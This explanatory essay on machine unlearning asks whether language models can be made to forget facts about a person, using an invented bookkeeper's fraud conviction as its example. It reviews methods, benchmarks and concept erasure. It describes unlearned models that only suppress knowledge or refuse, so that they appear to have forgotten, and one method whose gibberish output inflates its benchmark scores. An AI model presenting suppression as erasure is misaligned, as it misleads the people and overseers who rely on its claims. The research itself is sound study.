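# Can trained AI models be made genuinely ignorant of facts about people?

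## What it would mean for a model not to know a fact about a person

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained model lose something it learned from its training data. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and most of the early work grew out of privacy law, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, broadly any information that relates to them, even after a company has trained a model on it. A company can easily delete someone's data from a database by removing the row that holds it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no such row, but it can still answer questions about named people because its developers trained it on text from the web.

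Ilse Marrendal is an invented bookkeeper, born on 14 March 1979, who works for a haulage firm called Tarn & Holloway. Dozens of pages mention her job, including the firm's own site, trade directories and the results of a charity run. In November 2004 a court convicted her of fraud. One local newspaper reported the case under her name and took the article down years later, after a copy had entered a language model's training data. Marrendal asks the developer to make the model forget the conviction. What the developer would have to achieve depends on how the model holds the fact and on what "forget" means.

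### How a model comes to hold facts about people

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that followed, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Training on a page with the words "Ilse Marrendal works for Tarn & Holloway" raises the probability of "Tarn" after "Ilse Marrendal works for", without anyone entering the fact explicitly. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes layer by layer between prompt and prediction, vary from one question to the next.

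Models usually retain little from seeing a fact once. *Facts in Stats* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining, the long main stage of training. Knowledge built up through many small updates, which faded unless the fact appeared again. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The models first learned how common each value was overall. Their progress then stalled, for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they began to link values to names. During the stall they performed as well as an ideal model that knows nothing about any individual. The researchers call this level the "no knowledge" baseline. It is useful for measuring ignorance because a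 model that has learned only that many people come from Shanghai will sometimes guess a birthplace correctly.

In the usual account of recall, as Zucchet and colleagues summarise it, an early attention layer (a component that moves information between tokens) gathers the parts of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then work like a look-up table, adding what the weights associate with that name, and a later attention layer picks out the relevant attribute. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) show in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that the look-up is messier than this. They searched two open models for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can complete a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most could also be retrieved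 through at least one other set of layers. An edit that stops one set from retrieving a fact may therefore leave another that still can.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for single neurons that respond to one well-known person or place. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing 131 of the 200 candidate neurons reduced recall of the matching entity without disrupting recall of the others. Reversing the Barack Obama neuron lowered a score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was weaker in the six other models, and the test covered only popular entities, so it isn't evidence about little-known people such as a bookkeeper. The two papers are compatible, though, because Yona and colleagues changed activations and left the weights alone. When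 they replaced a name in a question with "X" and switched on the right neuron, the correct answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, against 1.8% with the wrong neuron. The neuron gives access to facts that the weights hold elsewhere, so blocking it makes the model appear to have forgotten those facts without removing them.

### A phone number, an employer and an unstated conviction

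Models can also memorize text word for word. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) manually checked 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in a public training set. They then prompted models trained on that data with up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), completed 13.6% of the items exactly. It reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, although it reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole numbers. Suppose Marrendal's phone number appears on only one page, an old flyer. The number is a rare string with only one source to find. Nothing else in the training data points to it, and nobody could guess it.

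Her employer is different, as her birthplace would be, because many pages state it in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* how much this variety matters. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, accuracy was 9.7%, although the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, it was 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li explained the jump using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe could predict all six attributes as soon as a model trained on varied biographies had processed the name, but when the model had seen only one fixed text per person, the probe could predict the employer only 2% of the time until the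 words just before the answer.

So a model may recite a page about Marrendal and yet fail a direct question about her. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) shows the same gap at a larger scale. The researchers inserted biographies into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters, some once and others up to 256 times. At 16 copies, an attacker who already had most of a biography could use the larger model trained on the smaller corpus to fill in the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker with only the name did much worse. Models also kept some attributes from a document and lost others. At high repetition, training on paraphrases made attacks from the name alone more successful. Marrendal's employer is likewise mentioned in dozens of differently worded pages, so removing one would change next to nothing.

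The conviction could also be a kind of fact that no page states but a reader could work out. This would be the case if the newspaper article had never entered the training data, but a prisoners' charity listed Marrendal as a speaker, a court calendar for November 2004 gave the initials I.M. beside a fraud case, and her published CV had a two-year gap. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this with chats whose invented authors revealed their traits only indirectly. When asked to match a username to one of ten descriptions, the models did barely better than chance. In the reverse direction, from description to username, the best result was 34%, on chats repeated 64 times. Those models were weak at this kind of inference, but a developer could not prevent it by deleting the document that states the fact, because there is none.

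### Three standards of ignorance

The weakest standard is that the model does not output the fact, which testers check by asking about Marrendal's past in various ways. But models fail to produce much of what they hold. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts that nobody had tried to remove. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning step by step before answering. Across the study, such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly.

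A model can even have a separate mechanism for declining to answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, unless internal signals for a "known entity" overrode the refusal. When researchers artificially triggered a sense of familiarity for a made-up man, Michael Batkin, Claude produced false details about him. Claude stopped refusing even though it had no facts about him, so whether a model refuses is weak evidence of whether it knows the facts.

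A stricter standard compares the model with a reference model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten (the forget set). The data whose knowledge the model should keep is called the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "unlearning" should be reserved for this standard. It rules out some apparent successes. For example, a model that refuses every question about Marrendal fails, because a retrained model might discuss her job and guess at the rest.

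But the reference model may also have learned the fact. If the forget set contains only the newspaper article, and a forum thread repeats the story, a model retrained without the article can still learn of the conviction from the thread. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything in the data that conveys the same concept. They acknowledge that developers may be unable to list every such example. The standard concerns documents, so meeting it would not settle Marrendal's question, which was about a fact.

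Erasure is the standard closest to her request: nobody can recover the fact from the model by any method that beats guessing. Someone who knows how common fraud is among convicted bookkeepers will sometimes guess right, so the fair baseline is guessing without knowledge of the fact itself. Erasure alone is easy to achieve, since a model with random weights meets the standard perfectly. But that model is useless, so every serious proposal pairs the forget set with a retain set. Because the standard covers any method, a test can refute a claim of erasure but cannot prove it.

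### How close is close enough

Training is partly random. Two runs on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of documents, end in different models, so it makes little sense to ask whether an altered model equals *the* retrained one. The usual definition compares two procedures and the range of models that each could produce. Retraining starts afresh without the forget set. Unlearning takes the model that has seen everything and alters it. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues give, unlearning is (ε, δ)-close to retraining if, for every set R of possible models,

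Pr[unlearning gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retraining gives a model in R] + δ

and the same holds with the two procedures swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how many times likelier any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. The number δ (delta) is a small extra probability by which the limit may fail. When both are zero the procedures are indistinguishable, and unlearning is exact. The form comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect a trained model.

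Let R be the set of models that complete "Ilse Marrendal was convicted of" with "fraud", and suppose that retraining produces such a model by chance in 1% of runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning can produce one in at most about 1.2% of runs. With ε = 3, that limit rises to about 20%, so the guarantee gives her much less protection.

Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured in either weights or behaviour, and the choice also matters. If the weights are close in this sense, anything computed from them is close too. Finding that replies are close for a certain range of prompts doesn't establish that they are close for other prompts.

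### Who is asking, and with what access

Whether a model counts as ignorant depends on what the person testing it can do. Suppose that the developer trains the model to decline questions about Marrendal's past:

| Access | What the holder can do | What may happen to the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Send prompts and read replies | The model declines, unless a rephrased or translated question gets through |
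| Fine-tuning through an interface | Also train the model further on chosen examples, without seeing the weights | A short extra run may undo the refusals |
| Full weights | Also read activations and change the weights | A probe may detect the conviction although the model never outputs it |

Solid evidence for the bottom row comes from models that nobody had tried to make forget. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), including questions about who is married to whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They define knowledge as the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher, so measured knowledge always depends on the method. A classifier that read the models' activations found on average 40% more knowledge than any method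 that used only their output probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14% in one model to 57% in another. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong candidate. Someone using only a chat window would conclude that the models didn't know those answers, even though someone with access to the weights could detect that they did.

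The classifier recognises answers but does not produce them, so the researchers had to add the missing right answer to the list themselves. How much this limitation protects a person depends on how many answers are possible. The list of criminal offences is short, so Marrendal's conviction is vulnerable to this kind of test, while her phone number is much safer because there are far more possible numbers.

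### Removing knowledge and removing its effects

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the review *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the knowledge, while suppression-intended methods restrict the model's output and accept that the model may still encode the knowledge. But the main family of removal-intended methods trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and Ren and colleagues conclude that in practice this suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it. In one experiment they describe, questions from the forget set ended up with internal representations far from those of other questions, while retained questions and questions the model had never seen stayed close together. A model that had lost all trace of Marrendal would process her name like the name of anyone it had never encountered, but these models had learned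 to single out the material they were supposed to have forgotten.

Yoon and colleagues instead classify methods by what they guarantee, which seems better because the designer's intention is not a property of the finished model. Their conference slides from Yonsei University, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), describe a common mismatch in which papers claim equivalence to retraining but build a control on outputs and measure whether the model fails to produce the targeted output. The slides give the example of a model that gets better at mathematics in general by training on a set of worked examples. Suppressing those examples in its outputs leaves it able to solve new problems, but retraining without them removes that ability. Similarly, a model that never mentions fraud might still write Marrendal a less enthusiastic job reference because of what it learned from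 the article.

Researchers and lawyers have taken four positions on what can and should happen to a fact about a person. Some hold that developers can make a model forget the fact after training, by adjusting the weights until the model is close enough to one that never saw the data. Others hold that developers have to keep the fact out of the training data, because nobody can reliably remove it once it has spread through the weights. A third, more practical view is that developers only need to stop the model from revealing the fact, since a fact that no user can extract does no harm, even if the weights still contain it. Opponents of this view reply that the data must be gone, and that a fact is still in the model if someone could recover it, even if nobody ever tries.

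## The case that a trained model can be made to forget

Developers of unlearning methods argue that no company could afford to retrain a large language model for every erasure request, because pretraining takes thousands of processors weeks or months and the requests arrive one at a time. They also argue that retraining is unnecessary, because the most Marrendal could reasonably ask for is a model that never saw the newspaper article. If a developer can change the existing weights until nobody could tell the result from such a model, Marrendal has everything that retraining would have given her. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) require the strictest version of this aim, exact unlearning.

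People like her may also be easier for a model to forget. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former US president, who appears throughout the training data. But they expect requests to concern documents that are rare in that data, and they are optimistic that a developer could remove facts about someone who appears only a few times without damaging the rest of the model.

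### Retraining only part of the system

Cao and Yang's original method from 2015 avoided retraining. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), their learning algorithm used a small number of sums computed from the data instead of the data itself, so deleting a record only meant updating those sums. A simple spam filter, for example, needs only counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. A company can subtract one email's words from those counts and get exactly the filter it would have had without that email.

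Neural networks have no such totals. Each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so removing the article about Marrendal would change every later update. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that Cao and Yang's approach needs an algorithm whose queries to the data are set in advance, and that nobody has an efficient way to train deep networks like that.

Their own proposal, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, limits how far a record's influence can spread. The developer divides the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Within a shard, the developer adds the data slice by slice and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the copy saved before the record's slice, and retrains that model from there without the record.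 The other models were not trained on the record, so they don't need to change. This achieves exact unlearning because of how the developer trained the system.

Suppose there are 20 shards of equal size. The article about Marrendal's conviction is in one of them, so removing it takes at most 1/20 of the compute of a full retraining. Removing the fact of who employs her takes more. If 30 documents mention it and the developer assigned documents to shards at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)³⁰, or about 21%. The developer should expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.21), or about 16, of the 20 models, which saves only a fifth of the compute. Putting every document about her into the same shard would solve this, but the developer would have to find them all before training, and many documents mention more than one person.

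The number of requests matters in the same way, and the gains from sharding disappeared once there were about three times as many requests as shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right label among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a network that had already learned from other images cut this loss to about 2 points, but then the starting network also has to be free of the deleted record.

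Sharded training seems poorly suited to language models. Each of the 20 models would see only a twentieth of the text, and models usually need to be trained on a fact several times before they retain it. Researchers still work on the method, but *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, applies it to image classifiers rather than language models.

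### Removal with a proof

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, accept a small difference from retraining but prove how large it can be. Their guarantee uses the same ε and δ as the definition of closeness given earlier. They prove it for linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results, and for convex losses, where the error forms a single bowl when plotted against the weights. Training such a model ends at the bottom of the bowl. Deleting a record moves the bottom slightly, and the developer can estimate where it has gone from the slope and curvature at the old position:

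w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* stands for the trained weights and w⁻ for the corrected ones. Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the bowl curves for the remaining data.

The correction usually leaves the model's weights slightly different from those that retraining would produce, and this error can reveal that the record was used. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. Shrinking that weight to almost zero leaves a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects it can still tell that the record was there. They therefore add a random linear term to the loss function during the original training, large enough to hide the error. The error accumulates with each removal, and once it reaches a fixed limit the developer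 has to retrain.

This works well where the assumptions hold. A developer could make more than 10,000 removals from a classifier for photographs of scenes before retraining it, if they accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

The assumptions don't hold for large language models. The loss of such a model has many valleys, so there is no single bottom to aim for, and Guo and colleagues say their method does not support such losses. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the developer would have to invert that table. Guo and colleagues get around this by leaving a large network fixed and certifying removal only from a linear layer on top of it. This works if the network underneath learned only from public data that nobody wants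 to delete, but the article about Marrendal is in the large network's training data.

One of their results also casts some doubt on the optimism about rarely mentioned people. When they ranked handwritten digits by the size of the correction needed to remove them, oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections and typical ones needed very little. They suggest that a model memorizes the details of outliers. A linear digit classifier is very different from a language model, but a criminal conviction that only one article reports looks more like an outlier than a typical example.

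### Running the training backwards

Approximate methods don't prove that a model has forgotten. Developers adjust the existing model's weights and then measure how it behaves. The simplest such method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Given "Ilse Marrendal was convicted of fraud", it repeatedly moves every weight in the direction that makes "fraud" less probable.

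Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the right answer less likely, has no built-in stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple classifier that each step changes the model by about the same amount even when the probability of the right answer is already close to zero. The model may come close to a reference model retrained without the data, but then it moves away. In an attempt to remove 1% of the people in a test dataset, the match with the reference was best after six steps and then got drastically worse. The models eventually produced gibberish on other subjects too, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

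Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from a technique for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as rejected and supplies no preferred one. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log[1 + (π_now / π_before)^β]

where π_now is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π_before is the probability before unlearning began, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, it can't fall below zero. Each step of NPO equals a step of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

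W = 2π_now^β / (π_now^β + π_before^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so W is 1 and NPO's updates are as large as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less probable, and the updates nearly stop. With β = 0.1, a common setting, W is still about 0.77 at that point, so the model changes much more before the updates become small. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

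Most developers add a second term that continues ordinary training on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that this also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suspect that it preserves the form of the answers, so the model replies in a fluent sentence with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would when it guesses. NPO is stable, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that it removed the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent did.

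### Redirecting activations and editing facts

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations. The developer picks a layer and a random vector u, then trains the model to reduce

‖a(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × ‖a(x) − a_before(x)‖² on the retain set

where a(x) is the layer's activation for a text x and a_before(x) is its activation before unlearning. The numbers c and α set the strength of the two terms. After training, later layers receive something close to noise when the text is about Marrendal, and roughly what they received before when it is about anyone else. Ren and colleagues class such methods as suppression-intended.

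In RMU, developers choose the layers by trial and error. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this weakness by first using causal tracing to look for the layers that store facts. They run the model on a factual sentence, run it again with noise added to the input so that it gets the fact wrong, and then restore the original activations one at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. KUDA then changes only feed-forward weights in a group of neighbouring layers that score highly on this test, and pushes those layers' activations for the forget set away from their original direction.

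Before applying each update, KUDA also removes the part of it that would harm retained knowledge. If x is a retained input to a layer with weights M, and D is the update, then choosing D so that xD = 0 gives x(M + D) = xM, and the layer responds to x exactly as before. Fang and colleagues relax this condition because the text to be forgotten and the text to be retained overlap so much inside the model that the strict version would also block the forgetting.

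Direct fact editing uses the same picture of storage to change a single association. A feed-forward layer first turns its input into a vector k, the key, and then multiplies k by a matrix M to get a value that carries the associated facts. In the simplest version, the editor chooses a new value v and makes the smallest change to M that maps k to v:

M′ = M + (v − Mk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Keys at right angles to k keep their old values, so the edit should preserve facts about other people. This is closer to what Marrendal wants than any of the methods above, since it could change what the model stores about her conviction without changing what it stores about her job. But the editor has to choose v, and a model that never saw the article has no particular wrong answer to copy. Replacing "fraud" with "theft" would make a new false accusation. The edit also covers only one key in one layer, and Hochman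 and colleagues found that models can usually retrieve a fact through more than one set of layers. Maini and colleagues cite earlier work in which sensitive information was still in the weights after this kind of edit.

### Benchmarks built on people

Testing whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one requires a retrained model for comparison. Maini and colleagues made this practical by using fictitious people in their benchmark, TOFU. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, based on assigned details such as a birthplace and the parents' jobs. Researchers fine-tune an already trained model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. As the reference, they fine-tune a second copy of the original model without those authors. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still lists TOFU among the most widely used benchmarks for language models.

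TOFU's main measure of forgetting rests on a number called the truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

For one invented author, Carmen Montenegro, the right genre is historical fiction and a wrong answer is romance. A model that knows the answer gives a low ratio of wrong-answer probability to right-answer probability. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference model. Its p-value is the model's forget quality, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as a pass. Another score, model utility, combines nine results on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. It is a harmonic mean, so one result near zero brings the whole score close to zero.

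A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and the smallest task has just 40 questions, which makes a difference harder to detect. A good score also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *Replay What Matters* (2026) reports the best forget quality among the methods it compared on that task, and attributes the result to teaching the model precise refusals instead of erasing knowledge. TOFU also provides a complete forget set, which Marrendal's developer would have to assemble, and it tests only the forgetting of whole people. Marrendal's case requires removing one answer about a person while keeping the rest, which Maini and colleagues acknowledge is a different problem and leave for later.

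The *RWKU* (2024) benchmark covers 200 real celebrities and uses facts that models picked up in pretraining. It has 13,131 probes for forgetting, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts. Other probes, described in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), check whether the model still knows about related people and still performs well on general tests. This is more realistic than TOFU in one way, because nobody taught the model these facts for the experiment. But checking whether the model matches one that never learned the facts would require a new pretraining run without the celebrity, so the scores show only how much less the model produces. Celebrities are also the people Maini and colleagues considered least likely to need unlearning. Researchers often test only a few of them. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, used the first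 ten, with 164 fill-in probes and 131 questions.

*MUSE* (2024) tests the forgetting of documents, with one forget set from the Harry Potter books and another from BBC News articles. It checks whether a model can repeat passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, whether a statistical test can still detect that they were in the training data, and whether the model keeps its other knowledge. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which nobody should be able to answer from common knowledge, and the answers are copied exactly from the text. MUSE also tries larger forget sets and several requests in a row. The news articles resemble Marrendal's situation more than the novels do, but MUSE divides them at random. The same politician can appear both in articles to be forgotten and in articles to be kept, so a model may be right to keep some facts about people in the forget set.

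### The best results so far

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU in 2024 reached a forget quality of 0.05, even when the model had to forget only two authors, and several models began to repeat single words. Later that year, NPO with a retain term passed that threshold for 20 authors. Methods from 2026 do much better on the usual scores.

In August 2026, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, presented a method with a definite stopping point. For each token in the forget set, the loss is

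max(0, 0.7 × log V − H)

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and H is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is. The highest possible entropy is log V, when every token is equally likely. Once the uncertainty reaches 70% of that maximum, the loss is zero and the pushing stops altogether, whereas under NPO it only fades. BLADE also takes three repair steps on the retain set before each forgetting step. If the loss on retained data goes over a set limit, the penalty for further damage rises quickly and comes down slowly.

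The table gives results for a model with about 1 billion weights after 20 authors were removed. "Overlap" measures how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's reply. The composite is the harmonic mean of utility, 1 minus the probability of the right answer, and 1 minus overlap. PDU is a 2025 method that also limits damage to retained knowledge during training.

| Model | Utility | Probability of right answer | Overlap | Composite |
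|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.322 | 0.691 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.797 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

BLADE's lead over PDU is small here but larger on the two easier tasks. On a model with 3 billion weights, PDU did slightly better for 10 and 20 authors. Both methods kept the model about as useful as the reference. Doing so would have looked very difficult two years earlier.

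Unlearning also takes little computing time. BLADE took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor to unlearn 20 authors from the smaller model and 38 minutes from the larger one. A company would have to do this repeatedly, and BLADE seems to work better than PDU under repeated use. In MUSE's news test, BLADE's composite score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 through four successive requests, while PDU's fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two. If these results carried over to large commercial models, the short computing time would be a very strong argument for unlearning. However, when the researchers briefly trained the model on the deleted data, this largely reversed BLADE's forgetting.

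BLADE also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, called adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, because switching off the adapters restores the original model. But this means the weights that encode Marrendal's conviction still exist, and the developer would at least have to merge the adapters into those weights and delete the original copy.

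A more basic problem is that BLADE scores higher than the retrained model, when the aim was to match it. The retrained model gets an overlap of 0.379 without having seen the authors, partly because answers repeat words from the question and it can guess an author's gender. BLADE's overlap is a tenth of that. Asked for the gender of one forgotten author, it produced a string of meaningless word fragments. Such output raises the composite score, because lower overlap always counts as better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had already treated overlap far below the retrained model's as a sign that replies were mostly nonsense. RMU comes closest to the retrained model across the three separate measures of any method in the table, though Ren and colleagues don't count it as an attempt at removal.

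Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend the broken output by arguing that a fluent wrong answer could mislead people, and that a developer can easily convert the fragments into "I don't know". This is a reasonable choice for a product, and a person in Marrendal's position might well prefer it to invented crimes. But it means giving up the original claim that the altered model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. If the model breaks down or declines to answer only when asked about Marrendal, users can also infer that it was made to forget something.

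KUDA also overshoots in places. On MUSE's news articles, the retrained reference scored 33.3 out of 100 on questions about the forget set, while KUDA scored 0.26. KUDA's score on retained knowledge fell only from 55.0 to 53.1 after unlearning, while NPO's fell to 41.3 and gradient ascent's to 27.3. On the Harry Potter books, KUDA scored 26.7 on the same kind of question about the forget set, much closer to the reference's 28.9.

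Other recent work suggests that overshooting is avoidable. EASE, the method in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), had the best aggregate scores on TOFU for a 7-billion-weight model at all three sizes of forget set, and matched or approached the retrained reference. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that raised their average forget and retain scores from about 0.75 to about 0.90 on an 8-billion-weight model. Smaller models tended to forget too much, so some of the overshooting may come from testing on small models.

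All of these comparisons with a reference share a limitation. In both TOFU and MUSE, researchers take a finished model, teach it the material in a short extra training run, and then try to remove it. Only that short run has to be repeated without the material to produce the reference, so training the reference takes little compute. Marrendal's conviction entered the model during pretraining, and the same weights were updated many times afterward. A comparable test for her would need a second pretraining run without the article, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

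## Erasing an attribute from a model's internal representations

Researchers who work on concept erasure test for ignorance by trying to predict an attribute, such as gender, ethnicity or a diagnosis, from the activations a model computes for a text about a person. The test doesn't require a second pretraining run or asking the model any questions. If no predictor beats guessing, the rest of the model can't either, because everything it computes starts from those activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and adds that it works only if the predictors are powerful enough compared with the model.

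*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) points out that recovering a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model's output depends on it. This distinction matters a lot for fairness, where the worry is that a model uses someone's gender. It matters less for Marrendal, because anyone with the weights could read her conviction from the activations even if the model never used it.

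### Removing one direction at a time

The activations at one point in a model form a list of numbers, or vector. BERT, an early language model, represents a text as 768 numbers, which define a point in 768-dimensional space. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold, so its output depends only on how far the vector extends in one direction, w, which is set by the weights.

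Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed removing that direction. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then subtract from each vector x the part that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Now w·x′ is zero for everyone, so the classifier gives everyone the same score. The vectors that score zero make up the classifier's nullspace, hence the method's name, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A new classifier can usually predict the attribute from another direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure until no new classifier beats always guessing the attribute's most common value.

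In one test, researchers tried to remove gender from vectors that represent single words. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male and female associations had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network was still 85.0% accurate. Another type of non-linear classifier did no better than chance, so an auditor who had tried only that one would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

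Running many rounds also removes information that should be kept. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT's vectors for about 390,000 short biographies, accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the line between the two groups' average vectors, protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed them less.

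### When a linear classifier can only guess

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean vector. A constant guess gives everyone the same prediction, based only on how common each value of the attribute is. The result applies to average loss under any convex loss function, including the one that most classifiers minimise in training.

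One direction of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a group is at least the loss it would have if everyone in the group had the group's mean vector. If the groups have the same mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than if it saw that one vector for everybody, which would limit it to a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, shifting the weights slightly in the direction of the difference between them improves on the constant guess.

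Many edits would make the means equal. The method LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where μ is the mean of all the vectors and d is the difference between the two group means. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Each vector moves along d, and the fraction determines how far.

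Suppose a model represents each person by two numbers, and the attribute is whether the person has a criminal conviction:

| Person | Convicted | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marrendal | Yes | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Person B | Yes | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Person C | No | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Person D | No | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

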